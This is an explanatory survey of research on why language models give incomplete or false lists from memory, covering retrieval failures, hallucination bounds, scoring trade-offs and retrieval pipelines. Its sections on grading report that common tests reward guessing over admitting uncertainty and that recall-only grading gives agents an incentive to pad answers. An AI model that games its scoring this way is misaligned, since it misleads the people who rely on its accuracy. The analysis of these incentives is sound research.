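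GPT-5 had much more trouble retrieving obscure facts than storing them. It had stored 98.4% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 90.7% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it retrieved 77.8% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages but only 52.9% of those from the least-viewed pages. Models can therefore still make more errors on obscure facts even when they have learned most of the ones tested.

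If the rates for unpopular pages applied to the thirty obscure lighthouses, GPT-5 would have stored the locations of about 27 and retrieved about 14. It would have stored the locations of roughly 13 of the 16 lighthouses it omitted.

Reversed questions gave a similar result. Without thinking, GPT-5 correctly answered 83% of direct questions about stored facts and 74% of reversed ones. When it could choose from several options, it scored 86% on direct questions and 91% on reversed ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one. Another possible explanation is that the options let the model work in the direction it learned. If asked which band first played at a certain venue, it can start from "Oasis" in the options and check where that band first played. Under either explanation, a model may leave an obscure lighthouse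 off a list of those in a county but confirm that it is there when asked about it directly.

The 95 to 98% figure is for facts from Wikipedia. Developers usually include Wikipedia in training text, so even its unpopular pages are likely to be there, whereas a lighthouse described only on an enthusiast's website may not be. The storage test also supplies a lot of context, which could help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. They also removed questions with more than one correct answer, so the study contains no list questions.

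A training experiment provides independent evidence that models store facts they fail to retrieve. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The models answered without reasoning, and the test excluded every fact used in training, but accuracy still rose by an average of about 27% relative to the starting level. On PopQA, the test of popular and obscure subjects, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 23.5% to 31.4%.

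The original models could usually produce the newly correct answers if allowed 256 attempts. Training mainly made those answers more likely to come first. It did not meaningfully improve results on SimpleQA, a harder test on which the models scored about 4 to 5% before training.

### How thinking helps and when it misleads

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that thinking let the models designed for it retrieve 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not retrieve directly, compared with only about 5 to 15% of the facts they had not stored. Thinking helped most where direct retrieval was weakest. With thinking, GPT-5 retrieved 79% of the stored facts from unpopular pages, up from 53% without it, which would correspond to about 22 of the thirty obscure lighthouses instead of 14. Thinking also narrowed the gap between direct and reversed questions from nine points to two.

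It is not obvious why reasoning should help a model answer a question that needs no intermediate steps. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with reasoning switched on and off, then altered the reasoning text of Gemini 2.5 Flash to find out what caused the difference.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a checked version of SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about entities. Writing the phrase only once helped less. On SimpleQA, the benefit increased with the amount of filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

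The content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. They then gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain that reasoning had produced in the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of many attempts, an effect they call factual priming. In one example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly but could once it had the names of the first nine.

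Priming can also mislead, because the model may invent the facts it uses. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were correct when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of these gaps arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. Among different attempts at the same question, answers were still correct more often when the facts were true, but the difference was smaller.

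Entries on a list may prime later entries in the same way, since earlier answers supported new ones in Yan and Jia's knockout test. A few correct, obscure lighthouses near the top of a list could therefore help a model retrieve others, and a lighthouse wrongly included from the next county could lead to more from that county. Neither study tested how a false entry affects the rest of a list.

Cutting a model's reasoning short can remove its benefit. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested methods that interrupt reasoning once it seems to have gone far enough. On factual questions, a small Qwen model scored 52.4% when it answered directly but only about 46% with two of these methods, which also used more text.

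### What can end a list early

Even a small chance of stopping after each entry can shorten a list considerably. Suppose a model could retrieve all 40 lighthouses but had a 5% chance of stopping after each one. It would reach the 40th only 14% of the time, and its lists would average about 17 names. With a 1% chance of stopping, it would reach the 40th 68% of the time and average 33 names.

One possible cause of incomplete lists is a habit learned from the examples that developers use in post-training. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the same model on three sets of examples, with maximum lengths of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. Asked for longer articles, the resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. This is good evidence that the examples limited article length, but a word limit would not explain a short list, since forty lighthouse names fit easily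 within even the shortest limit. A model trained mostly on lists of ten might plausibly learn to stop after ten entries, but the experiment did not test this.

A model that repeats itself can use up the space for new entries. *WritingBench* (2025) found that smaller models became repetitive in long outputs, and *LIFEBench* (2025) suggested that some open models repeated themselves until they reached their maximum length. Both studies concerned long pieces of writing, so they don't show how often repetition spoils lists.

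Some answers end because the software stops the model at its maximum output length. This limit matters for very large sets. At ten word fragments per entry, listing the more than 24,800 lighthouses in the Lighthouse Directory would take about 248,000 fragments, while listing 40 would take 400. Models may also stop well before the maximum. Most models in *WritingBench* wrote no more than about 3,000 fragments, enough for 300 lighthouses at the same rate.

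If the user says how many entries to expect, a model could miscount and end its list early. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that seven chat models often miscounted the items in a short list they were given. A model asked for 40 lighthouses might therefore stop at 36, although the study tested counting and not the decision to stop.

A model may end a list because it fails to retrieve another name. In the animal experiment, the next name had a lower probability just before a switch to a new category. If there is no other category to move to and no remaining lighthouse has a high score, the marker that ends the answer may become the most likely continuation. This is a hypothesis, because Leckie and colleagues studied switches between categories and not how lists end. If it is right, many lists that seem to stop too soon do so because the remaining names are hard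 to retrieve, and asking for a longer list could produce more false entries along with the missing ones.

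## How complete lists from memory are

Models rarely produce a complete list from memory unless the set is small and widely known. Their scores also depend on how researchers ask. One model scored an F1 of 0.27 on a group of questions when asked directly and 0.98 when guided through the answer step by step.

### Listing closed sets

Zhang and colleagues asked 11 open models to list the closed sets in *KnowledgeBerg*, which have 18 members on average, though half have 12 or fewer. The models received no documents or example answers.

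To score a list, software splits the answer at commas, semicolons and line breaks, removes duplicates, and looks for exact matches with the reference list, ignoring capitalization and trailing punctuation. A language model then checks the remaining items, accepting aliases, translations and small spelling differences. Each member of the reference list counts only once.

F1 ranged from 0.05 to 0.37. The table shows eight of the models, along with their accuracy on multiple-choice questions that require reasoning about the same sets. Guessing would get 10 to 12.5% of those questions right.

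| Model | F1 on lists | Accuracy on reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.37 | 36% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.33 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.27 | 33% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.25 | 39% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.17 | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.14 | 42% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.12 | 44% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.05 | 24% |

The best model at reasoning was among the worst at listing, and the correlation between the two scores across individual questions was only 0.002. Knowing the whole set could still matter. When Zhang and colleagues gave models the full correct list, average accuracy rose only from 31.9% to 33.9%, so a partial list was unlikely to help much. With the full list and an instruction to reason step by step, accuracy reached 46.8%.

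Many of the questions also require an exact list. One is whether more parts of the digestive tract come before the stomach or after it, and by how many. The correct answer is one more after it, and a model that omits the pharynx will get this wrong even though its list is nearly complete.

Two other remedies gave small gains on the reasoning questions. Taking the majority answer from 16 attempts raised accuracy by at most 4.35 percentage points, and adding retrieved documents raised it by at most 3.78. These results don't show whether either method makes lists more complete.

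### How the way of asking affects the score

Surprisingly, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters lists sets less well than a Gemma model with 4 billion. Answer format may be part of the reason. If a model writes "Antlia, a faint southern constellation", the software splits this at the comma and counts the description as a second entry. A model that listed all 12 members of a set, each with a description like this, would have a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. Long reasoning before the list could lower the score much further. Separate precision and recall figures would help to test this explanation, but Zhang and colleagues don't report them.

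The way a model is asked can greatly affect how complete its list is, as results from a 2026 competition show. AKBC (2026), a workshop on building knowledge bases, invited systems that use open models with up to 32 billion weights to state complete answer sets from memory. Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026), in *REAP*, used Mistral Small 24B, which is also in the table above. On the validation data, its F1 for naming the countries that border a given country was 0.27 with a direct question and 0.98 when the prompt had the model check the country's eastern, western, southern and northern edges in turn and a separate step extracted the names. The model evidently had nearly all the borders in memory, but the direct question did not elicit them in a usable form.

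Listing an award's winners, who can number in the hundreds, was much harder. Bui and colleagues asked six questions about each award: one general, four about successive periods, and one about less prominent or non-Western winners. F1 was 0.25 on the validation data and 0.37 in the final test, each with only ten awards. With a single question per award, F1 was 0.00. The zero probably reflects unusable output as well as poor recall, because a model that can name winners period by period should be able to name at least a few in response to a single question.

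Models can omit members even when shown every candidate. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or listed all that fit. Without reasoning, F1 for judging rose from 0.60 in a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 0.77 in the 72-billion-parameter version, while F1 for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48. The same models could write the rule as a computer program almost perfectly, so they had interpreted it correctly.

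Reasoning reduced GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01. It may not do the same for lists of a county's lighthouses, because a model can check a word for double letters but has no such rule for generating lighthouse names.

Leading closed models might do much better on long lists, but Zhang and colleagues did not test any on listing. They gave DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 3 Flash only the reasoning questions, where they scored 48% and 65%. They traced 42 of 100 wrong Gemini answers to missing or incorrect members of the set. The closest newer evidence, from *ListQA* and another 2026 test, is on short lists. The second test covers closed models on questions with two recorded answers. None of these results shows how many of the 88 constellations a leading closed model would list.

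### Lists with dates and facts with two accounts

Some list questions also require dates for each entry. *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models* (Dumitru, Venktesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces TLQA, a set of 1,655 questions about the political offices a person has held or the teams an athlete has played for. A complete answer for Joe Biden gives his years as senator, vice president and president. The average answer has 5.5 entries for politicians and 11.8 for athletes. The reference answers come from the summary boxes on Wikipedia pages, and human reviewers rated their completeness 4.75 out of 5. Models answering from memory gave incomplete lists and often matched entries to the wrong years, even though every subject had a Wikipedia page.

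A question with two answers is the smallest test of whether a model can give a complete list. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions about facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They looked for disagreements in web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text, and kept a question only if independent sources supported each account. The instructions tell models to state every value they recall if reputable sources differ, so a model that gives only one isn't doing so because it was asked for a single answer.

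| Model | Both accounts | Only one | Neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.5% | 55.5% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.9% | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The strongest of the 32 models almost always had some knowledge of the fact but gave both accounts only about half the time. Qwen3.5 27B did better than the slightly larger and newer Gemma 4 31B, so the Qwen models' low list scores in *KnowledgeBerg* are less likely to have come only from a lack of knowledge.

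The models often differed in which accounts they gave. For 81.2% of the questions, at least one of the 32 models gave both accounts; for the other 206, none did. The 81.2% is an upper limit on what choosing one model's response for each question can achieve, because a real user wouldn't know which response was complete.

An account of a disputed fact differs from a member of a set because the account may be wrong. For example, news reports gave either 78 or 80 votes in favour of a New Zealand marriage bill at its first reading. ElephantBench treats an answer that gives only the official count as incomplete, even though leaving out the other figure may be reasonable.

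### Writing out everything a model knows

Another approach lets the model choose the subjects. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) introduced GPTKB, a database that researchers build by questioning a model. They start with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and ask the model for short factual statements about him. The model then picks out the named entities in those statements, and each one becomes a new subject. For *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), Hu, Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 million statements from GPT-4.1 for $14,000.

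The method gives only a lower bound on how much knowledge a model has stored, because other prompts might draw out more. Calderon and colleagues found that models fail to retrieve many facts they have stored.

The first GPTKB run stopped at a preset depth, so it couldn't show whether the questioning would ever end on its own. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tried smaller topics. GPT-4.1 mini ran out of new entities in all 30 standard runs, ten each on ancient Babylon, a television comedy and the German stock index. It finished Babylon with about 1,670 entities, while Llama 4 Scout was still running on that topic after 96 hours and had listed 440,000, many of them invented or off topic. A list may therefore be long because the model keeps inventing entries.

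Stopping did not mean that the list was complete either. The ten Babylon runs produced similar numbers of entities, but for any two runs, on average only 33% of the names that appeared in either list appeared in both. Two lists of equal length would therefore share about half their names. Some of the mismatch is wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". When names with very similar meanings were counted as matches, 58% matched.

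Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, found gaps in the GPT-4.1 database. Marriage always runs both ways, but the database contained both directions for only 16% of its spouse statements. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing statements. It gave the right name 9% of the time, nothing 13% of the time and a false answer the rest of the time.

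### Accuracy beyond well-documented subjects

Ghosh and colleagues checked sampled statements against search results and judged about 75% true and another 5.5% plausible. Accuracy stayed roughly level as the questions moved further from Vannevar Bush, even though fewer of the entities appeared in Wikidata.

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used a similar method to produce whole encyclopedia articles, about a million of them from GPT-5 mini. The study checked up to ten claims from each of 1,000 randomly sampled articles against Wikipedia, which covered only 567 of the subjects. For those subjects, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%.

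The share of supported claims fell from 94% for subjects one link from the start to 56% for those six links away. The unsettled share rose from 4% to 43%, while the contradicted share never exceeded 2%. For subjects missing from Wikipedia, the researchers checked claims against selected other websites. Where these had usable pages, they supported 57.6% of the claims and contradicted 0.6%.

Saeed and Razniewski took this to mean that the model stays accurate on obscure subjects but evaluators lack the evidence to confirm it. A follow-up, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), concludes more cautiously that the evidence cannot distinguish rare knowledge from plausible invention. The cautious reading is better supported, because the low rate of contradicted claims is weak evidence of accuracy where documentation is thin. If a model invents the name of a lighthouse's first keeper, for example, a short web page about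 the lighthouse is unlikely to mention any keeper, so nothing contradicts the claim. The GPT-4.1 audit had no category for unsettled claims, which probably helps explain why it counted nearly 20% as false.

The three models in *LLMpedia* also covered very different subjects. Across the first 120,000 articles from each model, only 7.3% of all subjects appeared in all three collections. Saeed and Razniewski see this as a real difference in knowledge, but a model may contain knowledge of many subjects it had not reached by article 120,000.

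### What the results imply for obscure members

The sets in *KnowledgeBerg* are well documented, and its scores do not separate famous members from obscure ones. In the invented county, a list of only the ten famous lighthouses would have an F1 of 0.40. That is higher than the best model's average of 0.37, so a model could score at this level while missing every obscure member.

The repeated Babylon runs give more direct evidence. The overlap between runs was 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most Wikidata statements and 0.22 for entities not in Wikidata. Obscure entities were much less likely to reappear when the same model answered the same questions again. However, the model may have invented some of those missing from Wikidata, and invented names are unlikely to recur.

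ElephantBench shows a similar pattern for entries that independent sources support. Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in a large web collection supported each account, as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training text. They estimated that, with the other count held constant, the share of models that gave both accounts was 15 percentage points higher when the count for the rarer account was one standard deviation higher. The same increase in the count for the more common account, again with the other held constant, lowered the estimated share by 4 points, because models became more likely to give that account alone. If lists of lighthouses follow this pattern, more text about the famous ones would do little to help models list the obscure ones.

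## The trade-off between missing entries and false ones

A model's evidence that an obscure lighthouse belongs on a list is often inconclusive. Including the name risks a false entry, and leaving it out risks missing a correct one. One can therefore treat a list as a series of decisions about candidates, each with some probability of being correct. The calculations below assume that these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 35% of the candidates given a 35% probability are correct. Real models may not meet this condition.

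### When another name raises F1

Suppose again that a system has listed 24 names for a county with 40 lighthouses, and that each name has a 75% chance of being right, so 18 are right on average. The system has also considered 20 names with a 35% chance each and 40 names with a 10% chance each. On average, the 84 candidates include 29 of the lighthouses and miss the other 11.

F1 has an equivalent form that makes the effect of one more name easy to see:

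F1 = 2 × correct entries / (entries listed + members of the answer set)

For the 24 names this is 36/64, or 0.56. Adding a candidate with probability p of being correct adds, on average, 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. The fraction rises if 2p is greater than its current value, which means p must be more than half the current F1. A system reaches its best achievable F1 by adding candidates from most to least likely and stopping when the next one no longer helps. It then includes the candidates whose probability exceeds half the best achievable F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this rule for systems that sort items into two classes.

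| List | Correct on average | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 names at 75% | 18 | 75% | 45% | 0.56 |
| The same, plus 20 names at 35% | 25 | 57% | 62.5% | 0.60 |
| The same, plus 40 names at 10% | 29 | 35% | 72.5% | 0.47 |

The best F1 here is 0.60, so the threshold is 0.30. The names at 35% belong on the list even though most of them are wrong, and the names at 10% do not. Doubtful candidates are mostly obscure, so the threshold largely determines how many obscure entities the list includes. If the original 18 correct names include all ten famous lighthouses, adding the 20 doubtful names raises the number of obscure ones found from 8 to 15 out of 30.

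The threshold depends on how good the rest of the list is. If the system instead had 36 names, each with a 95% chance of being correct, its F1 would be 0.90 and its threshold 0.45. It should then leave out a lighthouse with a 35% chance of being correct, even though the evidence for that lighthouse is the same in both cases. Lipton and colleagues also showed that a system that cannot tell which candidates are right should list all of them. If it cannot tell the 40 lighthouses from 360 other coastal structures, listing all 400 gives an F1 of 0.18, while listing 40 at random gives 0.10.

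To apply the rule, a system also needs the size of the answer set, which is usually unknown. If it assumed that the 24 names and the 20 doubtful ones included every lighthouse in the county, its estimate of the total would be only 25. The estimated F1 would then be 0.73 for the 24-name list and 0.72 with the doubtful names added, so the system would leave them out. A system that doesn't account for missing entries therefore tends to exclude too many doubtful names.

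### Putting a price on false entries

Another way to score a list is to give 1 point for each correct entry and subtract c points for each false one. Including a candidate that is correct with probability p then adds p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive if p is greater than c/(1 + c). This threshold depends only on the penalty c, not on the other candidates or the size of the answer set.

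| Penalty c | Threshold | Score of 24 names | Score of 44 names | Score of 84 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 25 | 29 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 16.5 | 20.25 | 15.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 12 | 6 | −26 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −36 | −146 | −466 |

With no penalty for false entries, the longest list scores highest, as it does when an evaluator measures only recall. A search agent graded on recall alone would therefore have an incentive to pad its answer. With a penalty of 9, the best choice among these candidates is an empty list.

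Maximising F1 implicitly sets a penalty for false entries. A threshold of 0.30 corresponds to a penalty of about 0.42, so the system accepts names as if a false entry did less than half as much harm as a correct entry does good. The implied penalty is higher for a better system, but F1 cannot exceed 1, so the threshold cannot exceed 0.5 and the penalty cannot exceed 1. F1 is therefore a poor guide when a false entry does more harm than a correct one does good. The implied penalty also depends on the system's skill, which has no bearing on how much a false entry harms a reader.

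For exact success, which requires a perfect list, the threshold is 0.5 if the candidates are independent. The list most likely to be perfect then includes every candidate that is more likely right than wrong. In the example, no selection can be perfect, because 11 lighthouses are not among the candidates.

### Why a well-trained predictor makes false statements

The trade-off would matter less if developers could train models never to produce a doubtful name. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that pretraining works against this. Their result covers only base models, which have not yet had post-training, and only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday.

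The bound rests on the share of singletons, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text divided by the number of training documents, n. With a probability of at least 99%:

rate of false statements ≥ share of singletons − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are small when the training text is large and possible false statements far outnumber true ones. Calibration here applies to whole statements. Among statements that the model produces with a given probability, the average probability in real text must equal that probability.

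The argument starts from Good-Turing estimation, which shows that the share of singletons is a good estimate of how often the next document would contain a fact that is not in the training text. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much probability as they have in real text. Nothing in the training text separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and far more of them are false. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to false statements. For example, if half of all posts about lunches contain a fact found nowhere else, about half of the lunch statements that a calibrated model produces will be false.

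This proof relies on strong assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and the training text has no errors.
- The documents are independent samples from a world that does not change.
- All unseen statements are equally likely to be true.
- The model writes without a prompt.

Kalai and Vempala chose an error-free training text to show that falsehoods arise even under ideal conditions. Their assumption about unseen statements is more doubtful for lighthouses, because a tower named after a headland in the county is more likely to be in that county than one named after a headland elsewhere. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real facts can have such patterns, and that documents with several facts might lower the minimum rate of falsehoods.

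Kalai and Vempala also constructed a nearly calibrated model whose rate of false statements is no higher than the share of singletons, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general. Statistically, then, a model need not invent facts of a kind that usually appears several times in the training data, such as references to published articles. Models invent such references anyway, so the bound explains only part of the problem. Another possible cause is limited capacity to store facts.

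The share counts documents rather than entities, which matters for list questions. Suppose 970 of 1,000 documents about the county's lighthouses describe the ten famous ones, and each of the other 30 describes a different obscure one. Singletons make up 75% of the lighthouses but account for only 3% of the documents. (With so few documents, the correction terms would be larger than the 3%.) A model could make few false statements when it writes freely and still produce a poor list, because each obscure lighthouse counts as much as each famous one toward a complete list.

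The formula is also poorly suited to predicting error rates. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the effects of singletons and miscalibration on hallucination varied greatly in strength with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so it treats the relationship as qualitative.

Giving up calibration does not by itself remove the problem. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, kept the assumptions that facts are rare and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They showed that a model which gives any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, give some to falsehoods. More training data does not eliminate the falsehoods as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements. Under these assumptions, a model can reliably avoid false lighthouses only if it names just those it saw in training and omits all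 the others.

### Declining to answer and grading that rewards guessing

A model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the singleton bound to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it predicts text badly.

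When a model declines to give an entry in a list, it usually leaves the name out, which is much harder to notice than an "I don't know". It can therefore trade false entries for omissions without the reader realizing, unless it adds a note that the list may be incomplete.

Post-training could teach models to decline when they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than declining. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. They reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine graded this way. The tenth used a scale on which "I don't know" could score lower than an answer containing a hallucination.

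Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. This reverses the rule for false entries above by deriving the penalty from the confidence target. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. Stating the penalty lets one model adapt to every target. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one will each do better under some penalties, and no imperfect model is best under all of them. Kalai and colleagues add that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a test that gives nothing for declining still rewards a guess when the search finds no good answer.

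The argument shows which behaviour raises test scores, but not how many of today's false statements come from this incentive. It also fits lists only loosely, because the theory counts any response with at least one falsehood as an error. A list with one false lighthouse is therefore as bad as a list with twenty, although Kalai and colleagues note that degrees of error would be more natural for long answers. Tests that use F1 penalise false entries, but they give no credit for a warning that the list is incomplete.

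### Generation in the limit

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a related conflict without using probabilities. In its model, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all even numbers. An adversary secretly chooses a target language from a numbered collection of candidates. At each step the adversary reveals a member of the target, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. The generator must respond with a member that the adversary has not yet revealed, and it is never told whether it was right. It succeeds if all its outputs are valid from some step onwards.

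Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown earlier that no method can always identify the target language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a method can still generate valid members of the target language for every countable collection, meaning any collection whose languages one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

A generator that goes through the candidates in order, using each one until an example contradicts it, fails if a candidate that is too large comes before the target. For example, if the target is the even numbers and the first candidate is all whole numbers, every example fits, so the generator never switches candidates and may output odd numbers forever.

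The proof avoids this trap by moving towards smaller sets. At step t, the generator looks at the first t candidate languages and discards any that lack an example seen so far. It calls a remaining language critical if every remaining language earlier in the numbering contains it. It then names a new member of the last critical language. This works because only finitely many languages come before the target, and each one that does not contain the whole target lacks some member of it. Once the adversary has revealed those members, the generator discards all of these languages. Every remaining language before the target then contains it, so the target is critical, and the last critical language is either the target or a subset of it. Its members are therefore all valid, although the generator never learns which language is the target.

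The method avoids false outputs by limiting itself to parts of the target, so it can miss most of the target. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) describes cases in which the share of the target covered by these parts falls toward zero. Researchers call the extent of coverage "breadth", and much of the later work studies how much breadth a generator can have without losing validity.

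Full coverage is sometimes impossible. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) defines generation as exhaustive if, from some step onwards, the generator would make only finitely many mistakes if the examples stopped, and its output together with the examples would cover the whole target. The paper shows that no generator can do this for a simple collection containing the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of all integers from that one upwards. An adversary choosing the examples can always make it look as if the target has a lowest member, wait until the generator has settled on that, and then reveal a lower one.

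In another collection, the target is either all integers or all integers except one. Exhaustive generation is easy here if the generator may make one mistake. It can ignore the examples and count 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, which covers the whole target with at most one false entry. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives a stricter definition, under which the generator's output must eventually match the target exactly. Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that no generator can achieve this for the same collection.

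Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, report that for any countable collection of possible targets, a generator can eventually stop naming false members and still cover at least half of the target. They measure coverage as the share of the target's first n members, in a fixed order, that the generator names as n grows. No generator can guarantee more than half, even if it knows the target, because it gets credit only for members it names before the adversary does, and the adversary can claim about half of them.

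A generator can also name half of all members while leaving out nearly all of those in some very long stretches of the target. When Kleinberg and Wei required coverage in every sufficiently long stretch, the best possible guarantee fell to zero for some targets.

Allowing more mistakes does not always increase coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) considers generators that may keep making mistakes forever at a limited rate. For some uncountable collections, this made generation possible where it had not been. For another, no rate of mistakes allowed a generator to guarantee covering more than a zero share of the target.

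These results do not transfer directly to a list of 40 lighthouses. The theory requires infinite sets, because a generator that must always name something new would run out of members in a finite one. It therefore doesn't cover the decision to stop, which is central to a list question. It also allows any finite number of mistakes, so all 40 names could be wrong, and adding or omitting 40 members would not change a share measured over an infinite set. The theory also assumes that every member of the target set eventually appears among the examples, but an obscure lighthouse may never appear in a model's training text.

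True examples alone can never show that a set is too large because it contains false members. A model trained only on correct statements about a county's lighthouses may have no evidence against an invented one, and it can avoid the risk of listing it only by restricting the lighthouses it names.

### Which errors cost more

A long list is better if someone will check every name, because a false entry only takes time to check, while an omission may never be noticed. In the search for reports of harm from hexamethonium, an irrelevant article would have taken a few minutes to read, but the articles the search missed contained warnings of lung damage.

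If nobody checks the names, false entries can do far more harm than omissions. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases. A lawyer who cites six real cases and misses a seventh may lose little, but one invented case can discredit the whole document. Similarly, a tourist with a list of lighthouses usually loses less by missing a real one than by spending an afternoon driving to one that doesn't exist.

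In some uses, both errors are serious. Lipton and colleagues note that researchers have used F1 to evaluate systems that classify tumours as benign or malignant, where false alarms and missed cancers both cause considerable harm. According to Kalai and colleagues, the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the likely harm, but this harm differs between problems, applications and groups of users. No single penalty can therefore suit every list question.

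A single F1 hides these differences, as two very different lists of the county's lighthouses show:

| List | Names | Correct | False | Missing | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 18 | 18 | 0 | 22 | 100% | 45% | 0.62 |
| Inclusive | 76 | 36 | 40 | 4 | 47% | 90% | 0.62 |

The inclusive list finds 18 more lighthouses than the cautious list but adds 40 false entries. It is the better list if an omission is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false entry. Otherwise, the cautious list is better. Reporting only F1 makes the two lists look equally good, while reporting precision and recall separately lets readers weigh the two kinds of error for themselves.

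A system can also leave part of the choice to the reader. If it lists the 24 names most likely to be correct first and marks the other 20 as doubtful, a tourist can ignore the doubtful ones and a historian can look them up. This helps only if the names marked as doubtful are wrong more often than the rest.

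## What retrieval adds and where it falls short

A model that never learned where an obscure lighthouse stands can still list it if a search finds a page that gives its location. How much retrieval helps depends on where the names appear. Models did far better on *ListQA* when given the one page each question was based on, but retrieved documents raised accuracy on *KnowledgeBerg*'s reasoning questions by less than four points. If a set's members are scattered over many pages, a system has to find nearly all of those pages, because it can rarely list members whose pages it misses.

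### How a pipeline turns documents into a list

Suppose a user asks for the lighthouses in the invented county, and the system can search a large collection of web pages. Developers have already split the pages into passages, often of about 100 words, and indexed them for fast search. The system turns the question into a query, and a program called a retriever scores the passages against it and returns the k best. A language model then extracts names from these passages. Finally, the system merges names that refer to the same lighthouse and removes candidates that don't seem to qualify, such as a tower just across the county line.

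Every stage can lose correct names. In this example, the retrieved passages mention 80% of the lighthouses, the model extracts 90% of those, and merging and filtering keep 95% of what is left.

| Stage | Share kept | Lighthouses left, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 80% | 32 |
| Extraction | 90% | 28.8 |
| Merging and filtering | 95% | 27.4 |

The three stages keep 80%, 90% and 95% of the names they receive, so overall recall is about 68%. No stage looks bad by itself, but the final list lacks about 13 lighthouses. To reach 95% recall, three equally good stages would each have to keep 98.3% of the names they receive.

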